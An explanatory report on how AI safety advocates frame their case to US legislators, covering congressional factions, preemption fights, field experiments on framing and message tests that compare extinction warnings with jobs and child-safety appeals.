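# How AI safety advocates frame their case to legislators and build left-right coalitions

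## The choice advocates face, and the people they must persuade

AI safety advocates ask legislators for laws to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Typical proposals would require companies to test their most capable models, report accidents, or let employees raise an alarm. In the United States, this lobbying grew rapidly in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. By December 2026, several states had passed such laws, but Congress had not passed a comprehensive one. Advocates can focus on the risk of catastrophe, national security, children, jobs or the power of technology companies, but an argument that persuades one legislator may put off another.

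Advocates do much of their work in short meetings with legislators' aides. They get fifteen minutes, or thirty if things go well, and must decide which danger to name first. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Akash and hath describe the 50 to 70 such meetings Akash held in May and June 2023 while working with the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. Akash usually opened with global security risks from advanced AI, cited the Center's public statement on extinction once it was out, and sketched some ideas for regulation. Akash also mentioned loss of human control, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and AI that improves itself as part of a longer list of threats, but rarely made them the main point.

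The aides were more open than Akash had expected. Many could see how AI might threaten global security, and some already worried about it. But an aide has something like a hundred priorities, and many were glad that somebody else was thinking about the problem. About one office in ten was considering writing its own bill or taking a large part in someone else's. Akash found roughly four aides, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a great deal about extinction risk and were in a position to help.

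These are an advocate's own impressions of staffers, whose job includes being polite to visitors. A commenter under *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* who had tried similar work from 2018 wrote that offices hire many staffers for their skill at pretending to listen. Akash also reconsidered, later favoring more emphasis on sudden jumps in AI capability and seeing more interest in that subject than in 2023.

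Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, another advocacy group, reported 406 congressional meetings in less than two years. One of the most common questions in those meetings was what some other group thought of the policy. Offices mostly want to back bills that can pass, so an advocate has to know both the subject and the other groups involved.

### The terms of the argument

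A *frame* is the aspect of an issue that an advocate chooses to stress, and it affects which problem a law appears to solve. For example, the AI Risk Evaluation Act is a Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would require developers to submit their most advanced models for testing before deployment, according to Knapp (2026) in *Congress needs an AI framework now*. Without changing the bill's text, an advocate could present this requirement as a defense against biological weapons, a check on reckless companies or a way to keep dangerous tools from foreign enemies.

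*Salience* is how highly people rank an issue's importance, as distinct from which side they take. Akash's aides mostly agreed that AI was dangerous but did nothing, because the issue had low salience for them. Salience is also hard to measure. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that once voters care about AI, their concern tends to appear in polls under other names, such as jobs, inequality or "tech oligarchy".

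*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Catastrophic risk* is the risk of mass harm from AI, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. *Extinction risk*, which some writers call "existential risk", is the risk that AI ends humanity, the most extreme catastrophic risk. *Concrete harms* are harms that people already experience or can easily picture, such as a chatbot that encourages a teenager to commit suicide, a lost job or a higher electricity bill.

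*Preemption* is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It matters to safety advocates because the laws they have won are state laws. California's SB 53, for example, requires frontier developers to publish safety information and report incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Supporters of preemption say that companies need a single set of national rules. Advocates therefore face a trade-off whenever a federal safety bill would also cancel state rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September 2026 draft that combines a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws.

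### How a bill advances, and how a few votes stop it

A bill in Congress normally starts in a committee, whose chair strongly influences whether it gets a hearing and a vote. Most bills go no further. A bill that clears the committee can go to the full chamber. The House passes bills by a simple majority. In the Senate, a minority can refuse to end debate (the filibuster), and it takes 60 of the 100 senators to end it. Both chambers must pass the same text. The president then signs or vetoes it, and Congress needs two thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

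One way around the 60-vote requirement is budget reconciliation. *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that reconciliation needs only a simple majority, provided that each provision has a sufficient connection to the budget. Republican leaders tried this in 2025 with the moratorium, a proposal to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Democrats uniformly opposed it. Republicans held 53 seats and had the vice president to break a tie, so they could lose three senators and still win. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* names Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as three who rebelled, which used up the whole margin. After a late compromise collapsed, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

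Another way is to attach a measure to a bill that Congress must pass. Green-Lowe counts essentially two of these a year, the defense authorization and the appropriations that fund the government, and the Center for AI Policy submitted fifteen proposals for them in 2025. Late that year, opponents of state AI laws also tried to add preemption to the defense bill, but failed. Leicht thinks a single influential legislator can easily block such a late addition, and expected supporters of preemption to try attaching it to a child-safety bill next.

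The quickest route is unanimous consent, under which the Senate passes a bill if no senator objects. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to try it in September 2026 for a bill requiring AI companies to control a "kill switch". He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill before the midterm elections would otherwise be impossible.

From January 2027, Democrats will have at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats, according to Mesa (2026) in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*. With 54 senators, they would need six Republicans to reach 60 votes. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought on the morning after the election that Democrats might reach 56 seats and need only four Republicans. Overriding a veto would be much harder, requiring 13 Republican senators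 and about 35 House Republicans on Mesa's figures.

No one knows whether President Trump would veto an AI safety bill. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) treats a possible veto as a reason for Congress to settle on light rules. Hashim thinks that defeat makes Trump more likely to sign a strong bill. Leicht had argued months earlier that vetoing a rare bipartisan agreement would hurt Vice President JD Vance's chances of succeeding Trump. Advocates still need Republican support under any of these views.

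### The factions

Analysts divide AI politics in different ways. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts six camps across the country, while Mitchell (2026), in *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*, finds four coalitions on the right alone. Party is still the best first guess at how a member of Congress views AI. For NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* (June 2026), the journalist Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members by their public statements and bills. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans looked generally positive about AI, and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats looked generally critical. In each party, fewer than 15 percent took the opposite view.

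Mathur admits that the sorting was subjective, but the offices' reactions to it are informative. Enough Democratic press aides objected to the word "critical" that Mathur moved about a dozen members out of that category. Only one Republican office asked for a change, and it wanted its boss listed as very positive. So an advocate who expects a Democratic office to be hostile to AI may be wrong.

Industry-friendly Republicans are the largest bloc on the right. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* distinguishes two groups. One is a small, rich and well-connected set of enthusiasts, including the investor Marc Andreessen and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. The other is a pro-business middle that includes most elected Republicans. Members of the middle usually side with the enthusiasts, but they know little about AI and don't hold their views strongly, so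 they are the group most open to persuasion. They will make small concessions, such as asking data centers to pay extra for their electricity.

The populist right consists of conservatives who distrust large companies and technology executives. Hawley, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and Steve Bannon, the former White House strategist, are its best-known voices on AI, and they talk about lost jobs, damaged families and unaccountable billionaires. Tim Estes, who founded a company that uses AI to make the internet safer for children, told Mitchell that populists, pro-family conservatives and security hawks together make up at least 80 percent of Trump's base. Estes gave no data for this, and Mathur's count shows a very different picture among elected Republicans. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) describes protests against data centers by Humans First, a group whose chair, Amy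 Kremer, is a veteran of the conservative Tea Party movement. A source told Axios that nobody in the group had any access to the White House.

Security hawks want the United States ahead of China, so many share the industry's fear that regulation will slow American companies. But for the same reason, many also oppose selling advanced chips to China, which Sacks and the chipmaker Nvidia support. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, House hawks have kept pushing to restrict China's access to American technology, while most Republicans avoid criticizing Trump's chip sales in public. Hawley is both a hawk and a populist, so advocates may be able to appeal to him on either ground.

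Moderate Democrats tend to look for a bill that some Republicans could accept. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts wrote a draft with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. Mollenkamp reports in *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* that the House Democrats' own AI commission, whose leaders included the prominent moderate Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, rejected the draft the day it was released. Progressives want to go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a pause on building data centers, and Sanders also wants the public to own half of the major AI companies. Hawley dismissed public ownership but was willing to consider taxing AI companies to pay for a public fund.

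Unions took up AI out of concern for jobs. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, opposed the preemption in Trahan's draft, as did the American Civil Liberties Union. Gage lists the American Federation of Teachers among the backers of Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections) that campaigns against candidates supported by the AI industry.

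Child-safety and faith groups can reach Republicans who would ignore a union. In the moratorium fight, 130 organizations signed a letter warning that the compromise text could still undo state laws protecting children. According to the IAPP, that letter was apparently why Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee abandoned the deal. Religious conservatives also have an objection about humanity's place in creation, but not all of them want AI to slow down. In May 2025, a group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House asking for AI to accelerate "responsibly".

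Labels can mislead an aide trying to learn where the Alliance for a Better Future stands on AI. The American Conservative calls it a socially conservative policy group and quotes one of its advisers likening unconstrained AI development to a runaway train. Gage counts it among the industry's allies and calls it "pro-AI".

### The safety groups

- Americans for Responsible Innovation is a bipartisan policy organization that lobbies for AI safeguards and has fought preemption.
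- Encode, which Sneha Revanur founded as a teenager in 2020, co-sponsored SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic risk.
- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety and also co-sponsored SB 1047.
- The Future of Life Institute, whose co-founders include the physicist Max Tegmark, published the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.
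- The Alliance for Secure AI, under the campaign strategist Brendan Steinhauser, advocates both federal and state safety laws.
- The AI Policy Network is a bipartisan group whose president of government affairs is Mark Beall.
- ControlAI tells lawmakers directly about the threat from AI; García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes its campaign in the British parliaments.

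### Turning points, 2023 to 2026

- May 30, 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement, with leading researchers and AI executives among the signatories, calling the reduction of extinction risk a global priority.
- September 29, 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047.
- July 1, 2025: The Senate strips the moratorium from the budget bill.
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a narrower law built on transparency.
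- December 11, 2025: Trump orders the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.
- March 2026: The White House releases a legislative framework centered on preemption, and Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) finds Republicans divided over it.
- June 4, 2026: Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports the Obernolte-Trahan draft, which its sponsors later introduce as the FRONTIER Act.
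- September 2026: An Anthropic researcher resigns with a warning about extinction, and LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that senators of both parties are negotiating a safety bill in response.
- November 3, 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress.

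## How framing affects legislators: theory and field experiments

Most advice on how to present AI to legislators comes from advocates' memories of meetings. Political scientists have tested some of it in experiments in which they randomly assigned what each legislator read or heard, so any difference in behavior probably comes from the message. Few of these experiments concern AI, and the main one took place a year before ChatGPT's release.

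A frame could persuade an aide to open an email, change a legislator's mind about a bill, or change which groups get involved. If a sponsor presents a bill as a remedy for racial discrimination in insurance, civil rights groups and insurers will turn up to argue as they have for decades, and legislators will quickly learn which side their party is on. Researchers know most about how framing affects attention, because clicks are easy to count. The evidence on which groups get involved comes from case studies.

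### Emails to 7,300 offices

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the main experiment on AI. In late 2021, the two political scientists worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly all in the country. Each office received one of six emails at random. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and some, as a control, only gave background on the think tank. Each type came in two versions, one about economic and geopolitical competition and the other about social and ethical effects. One story described the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the other described the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition software.

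The emails also invited legislators to a webinar in December 2021. Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether anyone in the office clicked a link, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control group, engagement was 34 percent higher among offices that received a story and 28 percent higher among those that received expert information. Schiff and Schiff had expected expertise to matter more on such a technical subject, but stories did at least as well. Engagement did not differ between the competition and ethics framings, and they report in a summary for the London School of Economics that this held for both parties.

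Neither the abstract nor that summary gives the absolute rates behind these percentages, and those rates may be low. For *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (2022), Purtle, Nelson and colleagues emailed 6,509 state legislators about child maltreatment in spring 2021, and fewer than a quarter viewed the first email. If, for example, 3 percent of the control group had engaged with the AI emails, a 34 percent increase would mean about one more office in every hundred.

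The control email is also a weak comparison because it linked only to the think tank's website, while the others offered a story or a fact sheet. Some of the increase may therefore come from giving people something worth clicking on. The comparison between competition and ethics doesn't have this problem, since both versions offered similar material. But if few offices clicked, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, though it makes a large one unlikely, at least for legislators in 2021. Schiff and Schiff did not test a warning about catastrophe.

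Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more. Some American legislatures meet for only a month a year, and their members had the most to gain from outside information but were the least likely to look at it. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were also more responsive. These are correlations, because staff size and AI laws were not randomly assigned. Still, an advocate sending emails in 2021 would have done best with a well-staffed legislature that was new to the subject.

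Purtle and colleagues found a difference between the parties. They sent some legislators an estimate of what child maltreatment cost their own state's public services, along with local figures on how common it was. About 22.8 percent of these legislators viewed the first email, against 14.8 percent of those who got the local figures without the costs and 18.5 percent of those who got national figures. The cost estimates raised viewing among Democrats but not Republicans. Yet in a 2017 survey, Republican legislators had been especially likely to call local data and economic evidence important. Legislators' stated preferences seem to be a poor guide to what they open. This result is shaky, though, because the researchers gave every legislator in a state the same type of email, and the overall difference in viewing was no longer statistically significant in the models that allowed for this.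 The cost estimates did not increase clicks on the policy brief.

### From a click to a cosponsor

Clicking a link takes almost no effort, and the click may well come from an aide. It shows that a subject line or story briefly caught someone's attention, which matters to an advocate competing with many other priorities, but not that the legislator agrees or how the legislator will vote. In a small pilot for *Nudging policymakers on gendered impacts of policy*, researchers emailed 20 policymakers in Canada's Northwest Territories a link to a public pledge, and some of the emails included personal stories. About 35 percent of the recipients clicked the link, but none signed the pledge.

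The best evidence about public commitments comes from an experiment on veterans' bills, reported in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* (Zelizer 2018). Zelizer, working as a staffer for the veterans' caucus of a state legislature, prepared briefings on 16 real bills and randomly picked four for each of about 75 legislators. Zelizer then met the legislators one by one, with a page of research and about fifteen minutes of discussion, which is close to what AI safety advocates do in Congress. Legislators were 60 percent more likely to cosponsor a bill if Zelizer had briefed them on it.

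The effect was modest in absolute terms. Zelizer told the political scientist Matt Grossmann, who hosts a podcast for the Niskanen Center, that it took about 20 briefings to gain one cosponsor. Zelizer returned a year later and also found a sign that information spreads. Members of this legislature shared offices in pairs, and their assistants sat in the same room. The effect on a briefed legislator's office mate was about 60 percent as large as the effect on the briefed legislator.

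Briefings could also reduce support for a bill. Zelizer criticized one bill for a drafting flaw, and the legislators who heard this were less likely to cosponsor it or vote for it. Information widened disagreement too, because it won over legislators who were already inclined to support a bill but not those who were unlikely to. It worked best when the people providing it resembled the legislator, and Zelizer found that legislators trusted a group whose members came from different parties and ideologies. This trust lends some support to the bipartisan approach of several AI safety groups.

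Veterans' bills are an easy case because hardly anyone campaigns against veterans and most legislators knew little about the bills beforehand. Zelizer expects information to spread much less between legislators on contested issues they already know well. Even veterans' bills could fail despite having cosponsors. One popular proposal would have kept students in military training from running out of scholarship money before they graduated, but it would have cost perhaps half a million dollars, and it failed.

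Legislators also learn from colleagues who know a subject better. Christian Fong of the University of Michigan studied members of Congress who joined a committee partway through a session. On that committee's issues, colleagues who had often cosponsored the new committee member's bills then voted with that member about four more times per session. Fong regards this as a considerable part of their remaining disagreement, since they had already agreed 73 percent of the time. An advocate may therefore accomplish more by spending an hour with the member whom others consult on technology than by dividing that hour among four offices.

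### Whose story it is

A story's effect on policymakers may depend on who tells it. *The power of lived experience in optimizing US policymakers' engagement* (2024) describes five randomized trials in which Elizabeth Long and colleagues at Penn State emailed fact sheets on substance use to federal and state policymakers. When the sender described their own experience of addiction or reasons for studying it, more recipients clicked on the fact sheet than when the email had no story. When the sender told somebody else's story, fewer recipients opened the email, replied or clicked.

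In their last trial, however, emails about lived experience drew more replies than the control even when a researcher sent them on behalf of the person who had lived it, although recipients opened them more often when that person was the sender. The audience was also unusually sympathetic. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* (Brennen, 2025) reports that the team chose policymakers it had identified as "legislative champions" on substance use, and sent between 5,946 and 11,212 emails in each trial.

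Stories did well in the AI experiment even though Robert Williams did not send the emails about his own arrest. This difference from the Penn State trials might come from the topic, the recipients or the weak control email. The trials still suggest that a parent whose child was harmed by a chatbot, or an engineer who has left an AI company, should write to legislators themselves where possible, because the story may lose some of its effect when an advocacy group retells it.

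### Why some AI bills split the parties

Emails can't explain why Republicans in one state vote for an AI bill that Republicans elsewhere would oppose. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, looked for an answer in five AI bills that became law in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022. They propose four "partisan triggers", any of which can turn a new issue into a fight between the parties:

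- **Problem definition:** the harm that the sponsor promises to address. Secret software was a new problem, on which neither party had a position. Racial bias was an old one, on which both did.
- **Policy tool:** what the law would require. Republicans accept a duty to inform people more readily than tests, bans or new government bodies.
- **Stakeholders:** who testifies and lobbies. Business groups on one side and civil rights groups on the other make a familiar contest, while professors can appeal to both parties.
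- **Policy area:** the existing field to which a bill seems to belong, such as insurance, policing or education. Political scientists call such a field a "policy subsystem". Each has its regular lobbyists, favorite remedies and old quarrels.

AI touches so many policy areas that a sponsor can often choose which one to place a bill in. Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for choosing the existing policy area where a proposal will meet the least resistance, then selecting the arguments, remedies and witnesses that fit it. It resembles the older idea of venue shopping, in which advocates choose among institutions such as courts, agencies and committees.

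Idaho's HB 118 of 2019, for example, concerned software that helps judges decide which defendants to release before trial by estimating the risk of releasing them. Representative Chaney, a Republican, sponsored the bill, which originally required proof that the software was free of bias. The bill's supporters told a House committee that the software could bring racial bias into the courts.

Another representative immediately denied that such bias existed. A lawyer for Idaho's criminal defense attorneys objected that the existing bail system already discriminated against the poor and called the bill a "solution in search of a problem". Chaney then changed the argument, saying that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave to each factor and that "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box". The bill narrowly got out of committee.

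Chaney and the bill's other supporters also moved the discussion away from criminal justice. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of an algorithm in decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. This interested legislators who had opposed the bill, because the discussion was now about how the state used software on its citizens. Chaney dropped the requirement to prove that the software was unbiased and kept the public's right to inspect documents about it, with no exception for trade secrets. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.

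Factors other than the new frame also helped the bill. Chaney changed the text, which left opponents with less to oppose. The bail insurance industry also wanted the law, because it loses business when courts release more defendants without bail. Its trade association, the American Bail Coalition, helped draft and amend the bill, so Republicans could vote to regulate technology while siding with a business lobby. AI safety advocates may find similar allies in other industries that AI threatens, though such allies want to protect their revenue and may lose interest once a bill does that.

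In 2021, Colorado considered a bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for large exceptions. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote.

A year later, the state took up a bill to pause purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools. Although arguably tougher than the insurance bill, it won some Republican votes, including from vocal opponents of that bill. All six academics who testified favored it. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security industry association and one from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with little lobbying experience. Covering schools as well as police also kept the debate from becoming a simple argument over crime.

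In Illinois, the policy tool seems to have mattered more. Both parties backed a 2019 law requiring employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. In 2021, an amendment required some of these employers to report the race of applicants and hires. One Republican defended it as "dipping our toe in the water", but a few Republicans voted against it. The amendment changed both the problem and the remedy, so it's hard to say which change they objected to.

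Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the early agreement was shallow. Democrats may have accepted weak rules as a first step toward stronger ones, while Republicans may have accepted them because they cost business little, implied that using AI was fine, and might head off anything stricter. If so, an advocate who wins a unanimous vote for a light bill can't count on the same votes for the next one. Legislators also agree more easily about "unknown risks" than about a specific harm, but it's harder to write a law that works when the problem is vague.

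The study covers only bills that became law, so it can't show how often a sponsor chose a promising policy area and still lost. But its explanation of why the parties drifted apart fits later events. According to the study, AI companies learned to coordinate their lobbying, legislators moved from light rules to stricter ones, and AI became tied to issues on which the parties already disagreed. A safety advocate who presents a bill as protection for workers gains unions as allies but also takes on their old dispute with business.

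### Legislators' opinions before and after ChatGPT

Jacobson and colleagues also surveyed state legislators from December 2021 into early 2022. They invited 7,355, and 129 responded, or about 2 percent. The results are now mainly useful as a record of opinion before most legislators had used a chatbot.

| Share of respondents who said that | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
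| They would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Government needs to regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in online recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating work | 30% | 18% |

The parties had similar levels of concern about AI, and 65 percent of respondents preferred to start regulating at once, with no significant difference by party. The parties disagreed about what government should do and about uses of AI in fields that had long divided them, especially policing and weapons, as the theory of partisan triggers would predict. But the sample included only about 43 Democrats, and nobody from California or Texas answered. Legislators who reply to a survey about AI are also probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

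Republican opinion moved toward regulation soon afterward, at least in local government. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 local elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. Democrats supported regulation more strongly and consistently, but Republicans shifted notably toward majority support. ChatGPT's release between the surveys is an obvious possible cause, though two surveys a year apart can't establish it.

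As recently as 2024, a House task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats produced 85 recommendations on AI, and all of its members endorsed them. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS in 2026 that much of this bipartisanship had since "ground to a halt", and he partly blamed Trump's hands-off approach. Magaziner is not a neutral observer, but NOTUS also found a wide gap between the parties in members' public statements. Schiff and Schiff found that competition and ethics appeal equally to both parties, but their experiment took place in 2021, when legislators had few signals from their leaders about what to think of AI. The finding may no longer hold now that those signals exist, and nobody has repeated the experiment.

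A more recent poll suggests that state legislators are still making up their minds. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports an anonymous March 2026 survey of 40 members of the Ohio General Assembly. Among Democrats, 73 percent wanted federal regulation and 7 percent wanted state regulation. Among Republicans, 40 percent preferred state regulation, 28 percent preferred federal regulation, 24 percent were undecided and only 8 percent wanted no regulation. The sample is small, so each Republican accounts for about four percentage points. Even so, the most common Republican answer conflicts with the White House's push to preempt state laws. This gives advocates of state safety laws an argument based on Ohio's right to govern itself, which they can make without mentioning any particular danger.

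## Extinction or everyday harms: what message tests find

Safety advocates disagree about whether to talk about human extinction at all, and Schiff and Schiff's experiment doesn't settle the question because they did not send legislators a warning about catastrophe. Most of the evidence comes from message tests, in which researchers show members of the public different arguments and compare the responses. Extinction ranked last in both an American test and a British one. But in other experiments, reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about it, so the message may be weak but not harmful.

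### The American ranking

The American test comes from the Seismic Foundation, a group that wants to mobilize the public on AI risk. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 people in the United States on October 20 and 21, 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

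Researchers call this maximum difference scaling. Each person answered fifteen questions with four messages each, so they saw each of the 18 messages about 3.3 times on average. Across the whole sample, each message appeared about 3,500 times. The simplest score is the number of times people picked a message as most compelling minus the number of times they picked it as least compelling. A message picked as most compelling 1,200 times and least compelling 500 times would score 700, or 0.2 per appearance. If people chose at random, each message would score about zero.

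This method made people choose between messages, which is an advantage over asking them to rate each one from one to ten, because many people give everything a high rating.

| Theme | Overall result | Groups that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest score | Strong among people aged 65 and over |
| Children | High, with the least variation between messages | Strong among women and people aged 65 and over; second choice of people without children |
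| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Mainly Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | More often "least" than "most" compelling | Strongest among ages 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often "least" than "most" compelling | Ages 35 to 44 more receptive |
| Extinction | Lowest score | Worst or second worst in most groups; fourth of six among ages 18 to 24 |

Each theme was represented by only three messages, so one weak message could noticeably lower its score. Mental health would have scored about zero without a message about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. A better message about extinction might also have raised that theme's score, though probably not to the level of jobs, since Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the style of the message.

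Messages about AI helping somebody build a weapon of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, especially among Trump voters. That is a catastrophic risk too, so Americans did not reject every warning about mass death. The result is useful to advocates who lobby Republicans.

People in Seismic's focus groups cared a great deal about losing work to AI but rarely saw it as a political matter. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Advocates who raise the subject may therefore get strong agreement but few calls to Congress, unless they also explain what a law could do.

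### The British trial

Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, published a randomized trial in March 2026. The lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all.

Environmental harms scored exactly 100, so the index apparently measures each harm against the most mobilizing one. It shows that extinction came far behind, but not how many people it moved, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of people would act.

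In its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where charitable projects raise money, the lab planned to measure actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group, as well as intentions. By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. This is better evidence than a stated intention, but signing a petition is easy. The figure also covers the whole sample, so it doesn't show whether people who read about extinction signed less often. The lab had also warned in its proposal that messages that work in a controlled study might fail in a real campaign.

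The two tests had similar results for extinction but differed on the best alternative. Jobs came first in the American test but well below the environment in the British one. This may be because the countries differ or because the tests covered different themes. Seismic's American test had no environmental theme, so we don't know whether data centers and their water use would have beaten jobs there too.

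A harm can also frighten people without moving them to act. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Social Change Lab found autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. Yet at the February 2026 London protest described in the article, marchers often talked about data centers and water. The protest drew about 300 people at its peak, making it Britain's biggest AI protest up to then, though tiny compared with protests for other causes.

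Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. Social Change Lab had expected something like this, and its 2025 article for Waging Nonviolence put anger first among five ingredients of a successful movement. The link is only a correlation, and people who are already politically active may also get angry more easily. But if anger does lead people to act, that would help explain why the extinction message did badly. It's easier for people to be angry at a company that harmed a child or raised their electricity bill than about something that hasn't happened.

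### Weaker than jobs, or worse than silence?

Maximum difference scaling compares messages only with one another. Each time people pick one message as the most compelling, they must pick another as the least compelling, so the scores of all 18 add up to zero. Some messages would have negative scores even if all 18 were persuasive. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that trying to build a popular movement around catastrophic risk could be "counterproductive", but their ranking can't support that claim because it has no control group of people who heard no message.

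Studies that measure opinions before and after a warning suggest that it has some effect. In a pilot study by Wilson, participants read a three-minute article about superintelligence. Afterwards, 52 percent had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56 percent had become more supportive of federal regulation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and discussion at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of the probability of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent. People who start at 50 percent are not typical voters, but the attendees who knew least about the subject changed their estimates the most.

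People who have just read or heard a warning may give the answer they think the researcher wants, and they may have been easy to persuade because they chose to attend. A randomly assigned control group gives a better comparison. The largest study to use one is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. The study consisted of three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI escaping control or causing a catastrophe. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in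 content but not in style.

The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. Compared with the control group, ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31, but this was not statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of effects they were testing. A few headlines about extinction therefore moved beliefs slightly in the direction that advocates want. The low rankings in the other two tests are more relevant to whether such headlines make anyone more likely to call a legislator.

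None of these studies tested legislators, who hear the argument in private, can ask questions, and may regard preparing for rare disasters as part of their job. Akash found congressional aides more open to talk of catastrophe than expected. The public's ranking still matters to legislators indirectly, because it affects which issues voters write to them about. The "World Guardians", one of the two groups that Trippenbach and colleagues most want to mobilize, are affluent people who follow the news, vote and sign petitions. They also lean socially progressive, so they would probably put more pressure on Democrats than on Republicans.

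Organizations with an interest in the answer ran both rankings, though that doesn't mean they got the results they wanted. Trippenbach and colleagues believe that extinction is a real danger and want laws to prevent it, so their result counts against the message closest to their cause. But they also favor reaching people through everyday harms, and they chose the wording of all 18 messages. Independent researchers could test the same themes with different wording, add an environmental theme, and include a control group that sees no message.

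The concerns that mobilize people also may not lead to the laws that advocates want from Congress. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over issues such as chatbots and suicide will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could also reduce catastrophic risks. They compare this to the way separate worries about air, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy. But they admit that legislators might respond with age limits and content warnings, satisfy the public, and stop there. Such a law would do nothing about the most dangerous models, even if the message behind it did well in tests.

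### Why extinction may be a weak message

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the weak response to extinction:

- **Avoiding thoughts of death.** According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they protect themselves by dismissing the message and clinging to what they already believe.
- **Underestimating exponential growth.** People tend to expect steady change, so a forecast in which AI improves itself faster and faster seems unrealistic to them.
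- **The self-reference effect.** People remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

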